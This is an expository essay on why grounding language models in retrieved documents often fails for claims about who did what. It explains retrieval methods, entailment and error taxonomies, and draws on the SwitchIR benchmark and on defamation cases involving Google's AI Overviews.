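# Why grounding in supplied documents fails for claims about who did what

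## Grounding, and what a claim about who did what asserts

Grounding means supplying a language model with documents and requiring it to base its answer on them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one word or word-piece at a time, and it can answer many questions from its training alone. Some of those answers are wrong, and readers can't tell them from the right ones by how they are written. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe two further problems in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The training data doesn't include a company's private files or a patient's records, and it contains nothing from after the date when training ended. Supplying documents helps with all three problems. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented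 Generation Systems*, describe the method as the dominant one wherever answers must draw on knowledge from outside the training data.

The attraction is that the answer should stay true to its source. That is harder to secure for claims that assign an act to a person, a firm or a thing, because an answer that names the wrong doer can consist entirely of words from the document. Take this news item, which is invented, along with the companies and people in it:

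> Halden sued Morrow after Lena Ortiz, an engineer at Morrow, reported to the regulator that Halden had falsified test records. Morrow's director denies prompting her.

The item mentions five parties: Halden, Morrow, Ortiz, the regulator and the director. There are twenty ways to fill in "X sued Y" with two of them. The item supports only one of the resulting sentences, even though it contains every word used in the other nineteen.

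### How a grounded system works

Sometimes the user pastes a document into the conversation. More often the collection is too large to paste, so a search component picks the passages that the model receives. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides a practical system into seven stages, from preparing the documents to producing an answer with a citation for each claim.

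Preparation means converting everything to clean text and cutting it into passages, or chunks, usually with a small overlap so that sentences near a boundary keep some of their context. Where the cuts fall matters a good deal for claims about who did what. If a cut separates the two sentences of the Halden item, the second passage reads "Morrow's director denies having prompted her", and nothing in it identifies "her". Leung and colleagues report that when their own system was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the passage with the answer because it said only "the country" and didn't name the Philippines.

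The system then indexes the passages for sparse retrieval, dense retrieval, or both. Sparse retrieval represents a passage by the words in it, each with a weight. In the classic scheme, a word that occurs $n$ times in a passage gets the weight $(1+\log_{10} n)\times\log_{10}(N/d)$, where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $d$ is the number that contain the word, so a rare name like Halden gets a much larger weight than a common word like "after". Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With either method, the system represents the question in the same form as the passages and ranks them by their closeness to it. Sparse retrieval works well for names and serial numbers, while dense retrieval works well for paraphrases. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a system for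 scientific research that runs both searches and pools the results. Another model, the reranker, then reorders the pool, and the system keeps only the top few passages.

What reaches the language model is a prompt made of those passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the question. With $R(q)$ for the passages retrieved for a question $q$, Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of an answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ roughly as

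$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instruction};\ q;\ x_{<i})$$

Each piece of the answer depends on the passages, the instruction, the question and the answer so far. It also depends on the model's parameters, which the notation leaves out and which hold what the model learned in training (its prior knowledge). So the passages change the odds of each possible answer without restricting the model to their content. An instruction to use only the supplied texts also only changes the odds, because it is more text in the prompt.

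Citation and checking come last. The AquiLLM pipeline requires every citation to point to a passage that the search returned. This rules out invented references, but a real passage may still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. An attribution check is any test of that support. It can be done by a person, an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade another model's answer), or an entailment checker (a model trained specifically to assess whether a passage supports a sentence). In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) set up an entailment checker that estimates the probability that a reference text entails an answer and flags the answer if the estimate is below one half.

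### Faithfulness, factuality and entailment

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied documents, whether or not they are true, and factual if it agrees with the world. Researchers use these terms loosely. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, define a hallucination as a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", which is a failure of factuality as defined here.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, have a neat case of a detail that is factual without being faithful. A BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It did not give the year of the election. One model's summary nevertheless placed the election in 2016, correctly, and must have got the date from somewhere other than the article. (The same summary had a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin" seeking to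 become Labour's candidate, which was neither faithful nor factual.)

In the reverse case, the reporter got the Halden story backwards and Morrow was the one who sued. A system that answers "Halden sued Morrow" is then entirely faithful to the source, but wrong. Grounding alone cannot fix this, and the usual definitions do not require it to. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a sentence *s* as attributable to passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". They leave the quality of the source to other measures. Their test applies to a sentence's meaning in context, so before anyone judges it, "he was 25 years old" becomes a claim that George Harrison was 25 when a particular album came out. The same step would turn "the director denies having prompted her"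 into a claim about Ortiz.

Tests of this kind rely on a relation between texts called textual entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini defined it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005): a text T entails a hypothesis H if people would typically infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T, given ordinary background knowledge. The relation is directional. "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian", but not the reverse. T must also support every part of H, although the annotators accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain.

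However, what people typically infer is an unreliable standard for entailment. Readers of a sentence in broken English will tend to infer that its author is not a native speaker, but the sentence doesn't entail that. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, use a similar case to argue against a later version of the definition. They propose instead that T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses. The difference matters for claims about acts. Many readers of the Halden item will suspect that Morrow put Ortiz up to it, but nothing in the item justifies that suspicion.

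A document can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Valjakka and colleagues write $R \not\models c$ for a claim $c$ that the reference $R$ does not support and $R \models \neg c$ for one that it contradicts. The first condition is weaker, and by their definition an answer is unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported claim. The news item does not support "Morrow sued Halden", but it does not strictly contradict it either, because two companies can sue each other. (If the verb were "acquired", the item would contradict the claim, or nearly so.) A test that detects only strict contradictions could therefore pass an answer that reverses the two companies.

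### The parts of a role claim

A role claim is a claim about which party did an act, to whom, or who said so. It consists of a predicate, which names the act, and a set of roles that the parties fill. The agent does the act, and the patient is the party it is done to. Jurafsky and Martin (2023), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the agent as the volitional causer of an event. They concede that nobody has managed to define the role formally, because most agents are animate and act on purpose but some may lack one or more of these properties. A company that sues, for instance, has no mind of its own. PropBank, a collection of annotated sentences, avoids this difficulty by defining the roles separately for each verb. The roles for "sue" only need to distinguish the party that brings the suit from the party that has to answer it.

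Some claims come with a speaker as well. Ortiz's report is an act in its own right, with a whole further claim inside it. If each predicate stands before its roles, the Halden item contains these:

- sue (Halden, Morrow)
- report (Ortiz, the regulator, falsify (Halden, test records))
- deny (the director, prompt (the director, Ortiz))

The brackets matter because "Halden falsified test records" is part of Ortiz's report. A system that gives it as a plain answer is itself asserting something that only Ortiz has asserted. Taking the inner claim out of the last line is a worse error, because the director denies that claim.

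English can express the same roles in many ways. "Halden sued Morrow", "Morrow was sued by Halden" and "Halden's suit against Morrow" all have Halden as the agent, although Morrow comes first in the passive sentence and the third version has no verb. Word order can also vary in reported speech. "Ortiz told the regulator that Halden had falsified test records" puts the speaker first, while "Halden had falsified test records, Ortiz told the regulator" puts her after the claim. "Morrow sued Halden" uses the same words as "Halden sued Morrow" but reverses the roles. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event, but "the panther punched the tiger" describes a different one.

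Readers can often tell who did what from the meanings of the words, without relying on grammar. If a sentence is about an engineer falsifying a record, only the engineer could have done the falsifying. Denning and colleagues work with what they call reversible sentences, in which either party could equally well have done the act, so readers have to rely on the construction and word order. Lawsuits between companies are reversible, as are many of the other acts that people ask grounded systems about, such as accusations, payments and takeovers.

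### The case for grounding, in five premises

Jurafsky and Martin make the general case for grounding modestly: retrieval helps to base the answer on a curated collection, and a visible source helps the user to trust the answer or to spot a mistake. For role claims the argument needs more steps than that. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Retrieval brings the passage that states who acted.
2. The model recovers the roles from that passage.
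3. The model reports those roles, and not its prior belief about who acted.
4. The passage is about the party that the user asked about.
5. If any of this fails, a citation or a check exposes the failure.

The conclusion is that a user can rely on a grounded answer about who did what, as far as the documents themselves are reliable.

Retrieval matters because the model cannot tell who did what from a passage it never receives. Suppose the user asks who reported Halden, and the search returns only the sentence about the director's denial. A careful system would decline to answer, but a less careful one might infer from the word "prompted" and a pronoun that it was the director, the only person the sentence names.

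Having the right passage doesn't ensure that a model gets the roles right. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the prison sentences of two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz. The system answered that Ward had received four years and that Ruiz had the right to appeal within 30 days. Ruiz had received five years. Leung and colleagues attribute the error to the model treating facts about the two defendants as related and combining them wrongly. If a model can do this with the passage in front of it, the argument needs the separate premise that the model works out which party goes with which act.

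A model may also recover the roles correctly but report them wrongly. If Morrow had sued Halden several times in past years, and the training data was full of those suits, the model might represent the new item correctly and still write "Morrow sued Halden," because the probability of each word depends on the parameters as well as on the prompt. Showing that the model reads the document correctly therefore doesn't rule out this error.

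The premise about identity can fail even when everything else goes well. Suppose two companies are called Halden, a manufacturer and an insurer, and the user means the insurer. The system finds the news item, which is about the manufacturer, reads it correctly and answers "Halden sued Morrow". Every word matches the source. The answer should still fail the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, because in the context of the question it means that the insurer sued. But a checker that receives only the sentence and the passage cannot determine which Halden the user meant.

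Checking is needed only because the other four premises do not always hold, and nobody maintains that they do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holds 95 times in 100 and that their failures are independent. All four then hold together about 81 times in 100 ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$). Some of the remaining answers will be right by luck, but the user cannot tell which, so the reliability of the whole depends on the check. If the check were perfect, the other premises would matter less for safety than for usefulness, because a system that failed at retrieval or reading would merely decline to answer more often. But the check would have to verify the roles and the identity of the parties. A check that established only that the names and the act in the answer also occur in the passage would accept all twenty sentences about who sued whom.

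## The kinds of error about who did what

The twenty possible sentences about who sued whom differ only in which names fill the two roles. An answer about the Halden item can also be wrong about who said something or whether an act took place. The table lists six kinds of error, with an example of each and the part of the item that counts against it.

| Error | Wrong sentence | What the item has instead |
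|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Morrow sued Halden. | Halden sued Morrow. |
| Substituted party | The regulator sued Morrow. | Halden sued. The regulator only received a report. |
| Wrong speaker | Morrow's director reported that Halden had falsified test records. | Ortiz made the report. The director's only statement is a denial. |
| Two people merged | Lena Ortiz, director at Morrow, reported Halden to the regulator. | Ortiz is an engineer, and the director is someone else. |
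| Two events merged | Halden reported Morrow to the regulator. | Halden sued Morrow. The report came from Ortiz and was about Halden. |
| Allegation reported as an act | Halden had falsified test records. | Ortiz reported this. The item leaves open whether it is true. |

Every word in the six sentences appears in the item. The last sentence is five consecutive words from the item, so it would pass even a test that required exact quotation. It is wrong only because it leaves out the preceding words, "reported to the regulator that".

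A role swap keeps the act and both parties but exchanges their roles. A wrong-party error attributes an act or a finding to a party the source doesn't attribute it to. The simplest kind is a substitution, which keeps the act but replaces one of the parties. Naming the wrong speaker is also a wrong-party error, but it needs separate treatment because the statement may be reproduced perfectly. Readers would still be misled, since an accusation from a rival's director carries a different weight from one made by an engineer. Merging two people does more damage than a single substitution, because anything in the source about one of them can then be attributed to the other. Merging two events combines the act from one with a party from the other.

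Strictly speaking, the item contradicts only the sentence in which Ortiz is the director. If she were, "Morrow's director denies prompting her" would have to end in "herself". Halden and Morrow could have sued each other, the regulator could have sued as well, and the director could have made a separate report. The item contradicts those sentences only if they are about the same suit and report as the item. Someone who asks about "the lawsuit" assumes they are, and a checker has to do the same. Even then, "Halden had falsified test records" is only unsupported, because nothing in the item contradicts it.

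American lawsuits provide examples of both merged people and inflated allegations. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Large Libel Models*, law professor Eugene Volokh described a case of merged people. A search for Jeffery Battle on Microsoft's Bing produced an AI answer that introduced an aerospace expert and adjunct professor, then added that "Battle" had also been convicted of what Volokh calls essentially a terrorism offence. The man convicted was someone else, Jeffrey Battle. Volokh points out that an ordinary list of results might have shown the user two stories about two people.

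The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two closely related lawsuits that Sergii Grybniak brought against Google and X over AI answers that, he alleges, attributed a finding of fraud to a federal court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. The court ruled against him on registration but declined to decide the fraud allegations without a trial because the facts were in dispute. The parties then settled, and Grybniak neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Volokh thinks it seems correct to attribute the fraud claim to the SEC but incorrect to attribute it to a federal court ruling. If so, the answers both named the wrong speaker and inflated an allegation into a finding. The SEC's press release contains both its own allegation of fraud and the court's finding on registration,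 so a writer could produce the false version by attributing the SEC's allegation to the court.

### Cases on the boundary

"Morrow reported Halden to the regulator" names a firm instead of its employee, Ortiz. This isn't always an error, because firms act only through people. When Halden sued, for example, some lawyer must have filed the papers. Naming the firm is correct if the source presents the person as acting for it. A director who answers questions about the firm's conduct usually speaks for the firm, so "Morrow denies prompting her" is probably a fair paraphrase. But nothing in the item presents Ortiz as acting for Morrow, and the director denies any part in her report, so the sentence about the regulator is a wrong-party error. It would be correct if Ortiz were Morrow's compliance officer and had filed the report as part of her job.

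An unclear pronoun raises a different problem. Suppose the item read "Ortiz met the director shortly before she went to the regulator", and the director was also a woman. "She" could then be either of them. Korman and colleagues proposed asking whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring a claim, and neither reading passes that test unless the surrounding text settles the matter. It therefore seems better to call an answer that picks either woman unsupported than to call one choice a wrong-party error. A good answer would keep the ambiguity. A checker could easily miss the problem, since it may resolve the pronoun the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

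Another error is to give a true act the wrong instigator, as in "Morrow's director had Ortiz report Halden to the regulator." Ortiz did make the report, but the item mentions the prompting only as something the director denies. This error therefore belongs with allegations reported as acts, and it is worse than the case of Halden's records because the item doesn't name anyone who makes the allegation. A checker that doesn't separate the prompting from the report might mark the whole sentence as supported because Ortiz made the report.

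### How published taxonomies divide the errors

Researchers working on automatic summaries drew some of these distinctions before RAG was common. The FRANK scheme, published by Artidoro Pagnoni and two colleagues in 2021, starts from the predicate and its roles. It separates errors in the predicate from errors in the main parties or their attributes (entity errors) and errors in details such as time and place (circumstance errors). It also has labels for pronouns that point to the wrong thing and for false links between statements. The entity category is too broad for role claims. It includes "Morrow sued Halden," "The regulator sued Morrow," and a summary that gets Ortiz's profession wrong, so a count of entity errors can't show how many were swaps.

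Leung and colleagues classify errors by the stage of a RAG system that produces them, so that developers can tell which component to repair. They built a system of the kind that companies use and tested it on public question sets, one of which has about 6,700 questions in English and Chinese from domains including finance, law and medicine. Their taxonomy has sixteen kinds of error: three from chunking, three from retrieval, two from reranking and eight from writing the answer. They don't claim that the taxonomy is complete, and one answer can contain several kinds of error.

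None of the sixteen error types is a role swap. The nearest is "misinterpretation", in which the model misuses or misrepresents what it retrieved. Leung and colleagues put the answer that mixed up the defendants Ward and Ruiz in this category, but they classify other wrong-party errors differently. Asked whether H. Price or G. Torres had received the longer prison sentence, the system chose Torres, with four years. Price had received eight, but the reranker had placed the passage about Price too low to reach the model, so the error counts as "low recall". Asked whether Green Fields or JetWing had changed its board first, the system picked the wrong company. They call this error "chronological inconsistency" because the model had got a date wrong and put December before October.

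Developers need to know that these errors have different causes. They all mislead the reader in the same way, by giving the distinction to the wrong person or company. Adding up the sixteen categories therefore can't show how common wrong-party errors are. The same wrong sentence can also have any of several causes. "Morrow sued Halden" would be a misinterpretation if the model misread the item, and "parametric overreliance" if it relied on what it had learned about earlier suits.

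The taxonomy also includes an error that the Halden table lacks. When asked how much Green Fields had raised in December 2018, the system answered that the company had not raised any funds. The retrieved text had nothing about fundraising, so the system should have declined to answer. The equivalent error for the Halden item would be "The regulator did not act on the report", when the item has no information about whether the regulator acted.

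### Keene v. Google

AI Overviews are grounded summaries that Google's search engine generates in response to queries, using the web as the document collection and linking to pages as sources. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over several of them. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling of 14 September 2026 in the federal court in Chicago.

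The background is undisputed in the ruling. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon, and his conviction was later expunged. His memoir about the experience became the television series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that four Overviews in May and June 2025 contained false statements about him. According to one, he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions. Another attributed the sentence to the murders of three women, a third placed him in Butner, North Carolina, and the fourth described him as convicted of drug trafficking. Three of the four appeared in searches for his net worth. Each cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

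Some of these details are true of Hall, who is serving life without parole for kidnapping in the federal prison complex at Butner. The three murders fit neither man's record, as no court has convicted Hall of murder. So if the Overviews read as Keene alleges, they combined a wrong-party error with an invention, and only the wrong-party error could have come from a faithful account of Hall.

Keene's amended complaint of October 2026 suggests how that might have happened. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that another Overview, in June 2026, included the sentence "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina." An account of Keene's life has to mention Hall. If the system loses the sentence before it, a true sentence about Hall that begins with "he" becomes a false one about Keene. This is a guess. According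 to the complaint, Google told Keene only that its AI had made an unknown error.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Overviews are starting points and not statements of fact, that a disclaimer warns users of possible mistakes, and that users could easily have checked the linked article. Durkin let the claims over the three life-sentence Overviews go forward. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so whether one appeared was a factual question for later. Durkin also reasoned that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts and has no reason to doubt the answer. A citation makes further research seem unnecessary because it suggests that the summary reports what the source contains, which would also make any error more believable.

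Durkin distinguished an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. In that case, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. He had received fictional answers from it before, had read several warnings, and had received a reply that it couldn't do what he wanted.

None of this establishes that Keene's account is true, because on a motion to dismiss a court must accept the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts and ask only whether they would support a claim. According to Bot Mutiny, the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must also prove "actual malice", meaning roughly that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The amended complaint therefore stresses that he complained to Google three times in 2025, and it alleges new false statements as late as September 2026. Google had not answered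 the amended complaint by mid-October.

### The German rulings

In LG München I (2026), dated 28 May, the Regional Court of Munich I went further and granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google. In January, searches for the name of the publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam" had brought up Overviews that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested that combination. The Overviews connected the publishers with other firms and attributed a series of practices to them, including subscription traps and bills based on telephone calls that had never taken place. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers.

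Even a crude search of the cited article for the publishers' names could have caught this wrong-party error. The same search would not help in Keene's case, because any account of his story names both him and Hall.

The judgment supports calling the link to the other firms and the telephone calls a mix-up, but not necessarily every line of the Overviews. Interim proceedings require a credible showing, not full proof. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms, and Google offered nothing of substance against it, so the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the case. For other claims, such as that the publishers demanded money from customers who had already paid, Google pointed to reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers themselves. The court did not find that those customers were wrong. It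 held that Google had to show the claims were true, and that reviews by unknown users were not enough.

The publishers also lost on two points. They had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was untrue, and the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. They objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, but neither Overview contained it. At most, readers might have inferred it.

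Google's main defence was that it automatically displays other people's information without adopting it, and so is liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. It added that the links show readers where the content comes from, and that readers know not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they made connections found on none of the linked pages. Readers' ability to check a claim does not normally free the person who makes it from liability. The judges also noted that Google could have compared the Overviews with the pages behind them, and had not done so even after the publishers complained.

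By the time of the judgment, Google's system was producing different Overviews for the search, including one that explicitly warned against confusing the shop with the dubious firm. A Google spokesperson quoted in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and announced an appeal.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's account of both decisions, reports that four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court of Berlin II refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The Berlin claims concerned trade marks and unfair competition rather than a false accusation, so the decisions don't conflict directly, but they disagree about how people read these summaries. If the Berlin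 court is right, readers know that a claim's authority lies in the linked pages. In the Munich case, a reader who followed the first link would have found an article about someone else.

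## Whether retrieval finds the passage with the right direction

The first premise is that retrieval finds the passage that states who acted. Suppose the collection contains the Halden item and an older report that begins "Morrow sued Halden over unpaid invoices". Someone who asks about the suit that Halden brought needs the Halden item, but both passages are about a lawsuit between the same two companies. Sparse retrieval can't distinguish "Halden sued Morrow" from "Morrow sued Halden", because both contain the same words. Dense retrieval has a better chance, since its neural network receives the words in order.

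### How dense retrieval compares texts

A dense retriever splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that also reflects the tokens around it. It then pools these vectors, often by averaging them, into a single vector, the embedding of the whole text. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $p$:

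$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Averaging token vectors gives the two sentences about Halden and Morrow different vectors, but these tend to lie close together. They differ because each token's vector depends on the words around it. If every word had one fixed vector, the averages would be identical, because order doesn't affect a sum. Training encourages this closeness by rewarding the retriever for placing texts on the same topic near each other.

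Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that the problem is built into the method. They rely on a geometric result about models that match images with text. If the vector for a phrase has to stay close to the vectors for each of its main concepts, it ends up as roughly their sum, which doesn't record which concept had which role. They extend this to text informally, without a full proof, but their measurements are consistent with it. After standard training, sentences that differed only in word order or in which word modified which still scored about as close to each other as questions did to their correct passages.

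Negation causes similar trouble. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with two harmless extra words and 0.98 to its negation. A retriever that scored sentences this way would struggle to distinguish a report that Morrow's director prompted Ortiz from his denial.

Late interaction avoids pooling. The system keeps a vector for every token and, for each token of the question, finds the best match anywhere in the passage. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, MaxSim, as

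$$s(q,d)=\sum_{t}\max_{j}\; Q_t\cdot D_j$$

where $Q_t$ is the vector for token $t$ of the question and $D_j$ the vector for token $j$ of the passage. This keeps more detail but doesn't help much with roles, because "Halden" finds a good match in both sentences wherever it stands. Ralev and colleagues tested the rule on 5,964 pairs of sentences that differed in negation, order or spatial relation, and it scored them as nearly identical.

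A reranker usually processes the question and one passage together, so each word of one can affect how the model interprets the other. This is too slow for a whole collection, so systems use it only on a shortlist. Joint processing helps the reranker tell who sued whom, but less than one might expect.

### SwitchIR

Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, built SwitchIR to test whether a retrieval model can find the passage with the right direction. Each item has a fixed query and two passages that differ in the direction of a relation. In one item, the first passage has signal Aurora causing response Kestrel, and the second has the reverse. An instruction specifies one direction, and the model has to rank the matching passage first. The test covers six types of relation: cause and effect, earlier and later, larger and smaller, container and contents, giver and receiver, and agent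 and patient.

Each direction comes in two equivalent wordings, so each item has four instructions. On the strictest score, an item counts only if the model ranks the passages correctly under all four, and ties count as errors. Guessing independently on each instruction would succeed one time in sixteen, or 0.0625. A controlled set contains 600 such items written from templates. A more realistic set contains 100, which a language model helped rewrite and Wu and Zhang checked by hand.

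They also included two comparisons. In one, a visible attribute determines the right passage, such as whether it is about teenage or adult users. In the other, the instructions use the same words but swap what to include and what to exclude. The table gives the controlled score first and the realistic score second.

| System | Visible attribute | Include or exclude | Reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
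| Seven neural retrievers, average | 0.986 / 0.943 | 0.923 / 0.679 | 0.015 / 0.084 |
| Smaller reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 1.000 / 0.650 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.090 |
| Larger reranker (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.292 / 0.470 |
| Guessing | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The seven retrievers are six embedding models and one late-interaction model. Their average of 0.015 is below chance. A model that ignores direction would also score below chance, because it ranks the same passage first whatever the instruction. It is right half the time but never gets all four instructions right.

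Someone with a single question will care more about how often the model ranks one pair correctly. In the controlled set, the retrievers did so in about 54% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the larger reranker did so in about 80%. The joint score is still the better measure of whether a model uses direction, because a lucky preference for one passage can't inflate it.

In an ordinary grounded system, the direction is part of the question rather than in a separate instruction, but this probably makes little difference. When Wu and Zhang joined the instruction and the query into one text, the retrievers' average fell slightly, to 0.007 in the controlled set and 0.061 in the realistic one. Good scores on general tests of instruction-following are also weak evidence that a model will find the passage with the right direction. Of the six embedding models, Promptriever did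 best on one such test, FollowIR, but scored zero on reversed relations in the controlled set.

### The condition for getting both directions right

Wu and Zhang also worked out what has to happen inside the similarity scores for an embedding model to succeed. Let $x_H$ be the vector for a request about Halden's suit and $x_M$ the vector for a request about Morrow's. Let $y_H$ and $y_M$ be the vectors for the matching passages, all of length 1. The correct passage leads by

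$$m_H=x_H\cdot(y_H-y_M),\qquad m_M=x_M\cdot(y_M-y_H)$$

and the model gets both directions right only if both leads are positive. Now define

$$b=\tfrac12(x_H+x_M)\cdot(y_H-y_M),\qquad r=\tfrac12(x_H-x_M)\cdot(y_H-y_M)$$

The first quantity, $b$, is the model's preference for one passage regardless of which direction the user requests. The second, $r$, is the part of the lead that follows the request. Adding and subtracting them gives $m_H=r+b$ and $m_M=r-b$, which are both positive exactly when $r>|b|$.

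Suppose a request for Halden's suit scores 0.83 against the Halden passage and 0.80 against the Morrow passage, while a request for Morrow's suit scores 0.82 and 0.81 against the same passages. The right passage's leads are $m_H=0.03$ and $m_M=-0.01$, so $b=0.02$ and $r=0.01$. The change of direction does affect the scores, shrinking the Halden passage's advantage from 0.03 to 0.01. But the Halden passage still ranks first for both requests, so the user who wanted Morrow's suit gets the wrong one. If $r$ were 0.03 with the same $b$, the leads would be 0.05 and 0.01, and both rankings would be right.

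The preference $b$ can come from anything that makes one passage a better match regardless of direction, such as its length or how prominently it mentions the lawsuit. A small response to direction is therefore enough only when the two passages otherwise match almost equally well, and real documents rarely do.

Wu and Zhang measured both quantities in four embedding models. Depending on the model, the condition held in 14% to 26% of controlled cases and 14% to 33% of realistic ones. They conclude that the main failure is a response in the right direction that is too weak to overcome the preference. That fits the realistic set, where these weak responses account for 46% to 59% of cases. In the controlled set, weak responses account for at most 37% of cases, which leaves at least 37% where the response was zero or went the wrong way and a smaller preference would not have helped.

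### Whether training can fix it

Embedding models can learn to find the passage with the right direction. Wu and Zhang fine-tuned two of the models on controlled items, first on one relation type at a time. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, then scored 99% on new items of the same type but only 28% on the other five types. On the realistic set, it scored 65% and 26%.

Training on five types and testing on the sixth worked much better. The larger model reached 92.5% on the unseen type in the controlled set and 70.1% in the realistic set, up from 0% and 9.9%. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 35.7% and 13.5%. On realistic items, the larger model reached 97.5% when the unseen type was agent and patient, which covers lawsuits, but only 17.6% when it was container and contents.

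Those results cover choices between two passages, not the training's effect on ordinary search. Ralev and colleagues measured that effect, with less encouraging results. They trained four encoders on ordinary search questions, then repeated the training with about 24,000 extra examples of similarly worded sentences that the encoders should keep apart. General retrieval quality fell by 8% to 9% in three small encoders and by 40% in a larger one. The extra examples clearly helped with negation and spatial relations, but less clearly with order and roles.

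The two studies used different models and training methods, so they don't contradict each other. A large encoder may be able to represent both topic and direction where a small one cannot, but neither study tests this. Ralev and colleagues recommend leaving the first search unchanged and adding a separate check. They tested a small network that receives the grid of similarities between the tokens of two texts. The high values run along the diagonal if the texts match in order, and move off it if the parties have changed places. The network can learn this pattern, which MaxSim discards.

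### Passages that have lost their referents

A retriever that handled direction perfectly could still miss a passage that doesn't name the parties. Leung and colleagues' system missed the passage about typhoons that said only "the country". Company documents have the same problem. *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) describes a table of operating income whose heading, which gives the company's name and the year, ended up in another passage. A search may then return a similar table from the wrong company.

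One common remedy, late chunking, runs the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it into passages, so that the vector for "the country" can reflect an earlier "the Philippines". Another common remedy is to have a language model write a short prefix identifying each passage's subject.

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced a benchmark, ConTEB, that tests both. For its football and geography collections, a language model rewrote all but the first passage of each document to remove explicit mentions of the subject. A standard embedding model scored 0.19 on football and 0.56 on geography in nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passages rank higher in the first ten results. Late chunking raised these scores to 0.55 and 0.90, and written prefixes did about as well.

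The choice between the remedies matters when a reranker is used, because late chunking puts the missing context only into the vector, while the reranker receives the bare text. Hou and Chen tested this on ConTEB with an embedding model from Perplexity that takes in document context. Reranking lowered its score from 0.821 to 0.731, and adding written prefixes to the reranker's input raised it to 0.814. Hou and Chen then trained a small model to write better prefixes and reached 0.853, compared with 0.648 for the same retriever and reranker without context.

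These gains are large partly because the passages in ConTEB were chosen because they need context. Ordinary documents probably repeat names often enough that most passages don't need it. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, compared several methods on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, using a related score. Cutting passages at section boundaries instead of at fixed lengths raised the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the papers. Putting the section's headings in front of each passage added only another 0.011 and 0.009. Fixed-length passages with prefixes from a language model did worse than passages cut at section boundaries without prefixes.

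As a control, Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tried headings from other documents. These gave no benefit on Wikipedia and lowered the score on the papers, so real headings help because of their content, not just because they add text. It would be reasonable to fix the cuts first and then add prefixes where passages depend heavily on earlier text, as in company filings. On questions about such filings, Hou and Chen's prefixes raised the score from 0.339 to 0.525, which still leaves many misses.

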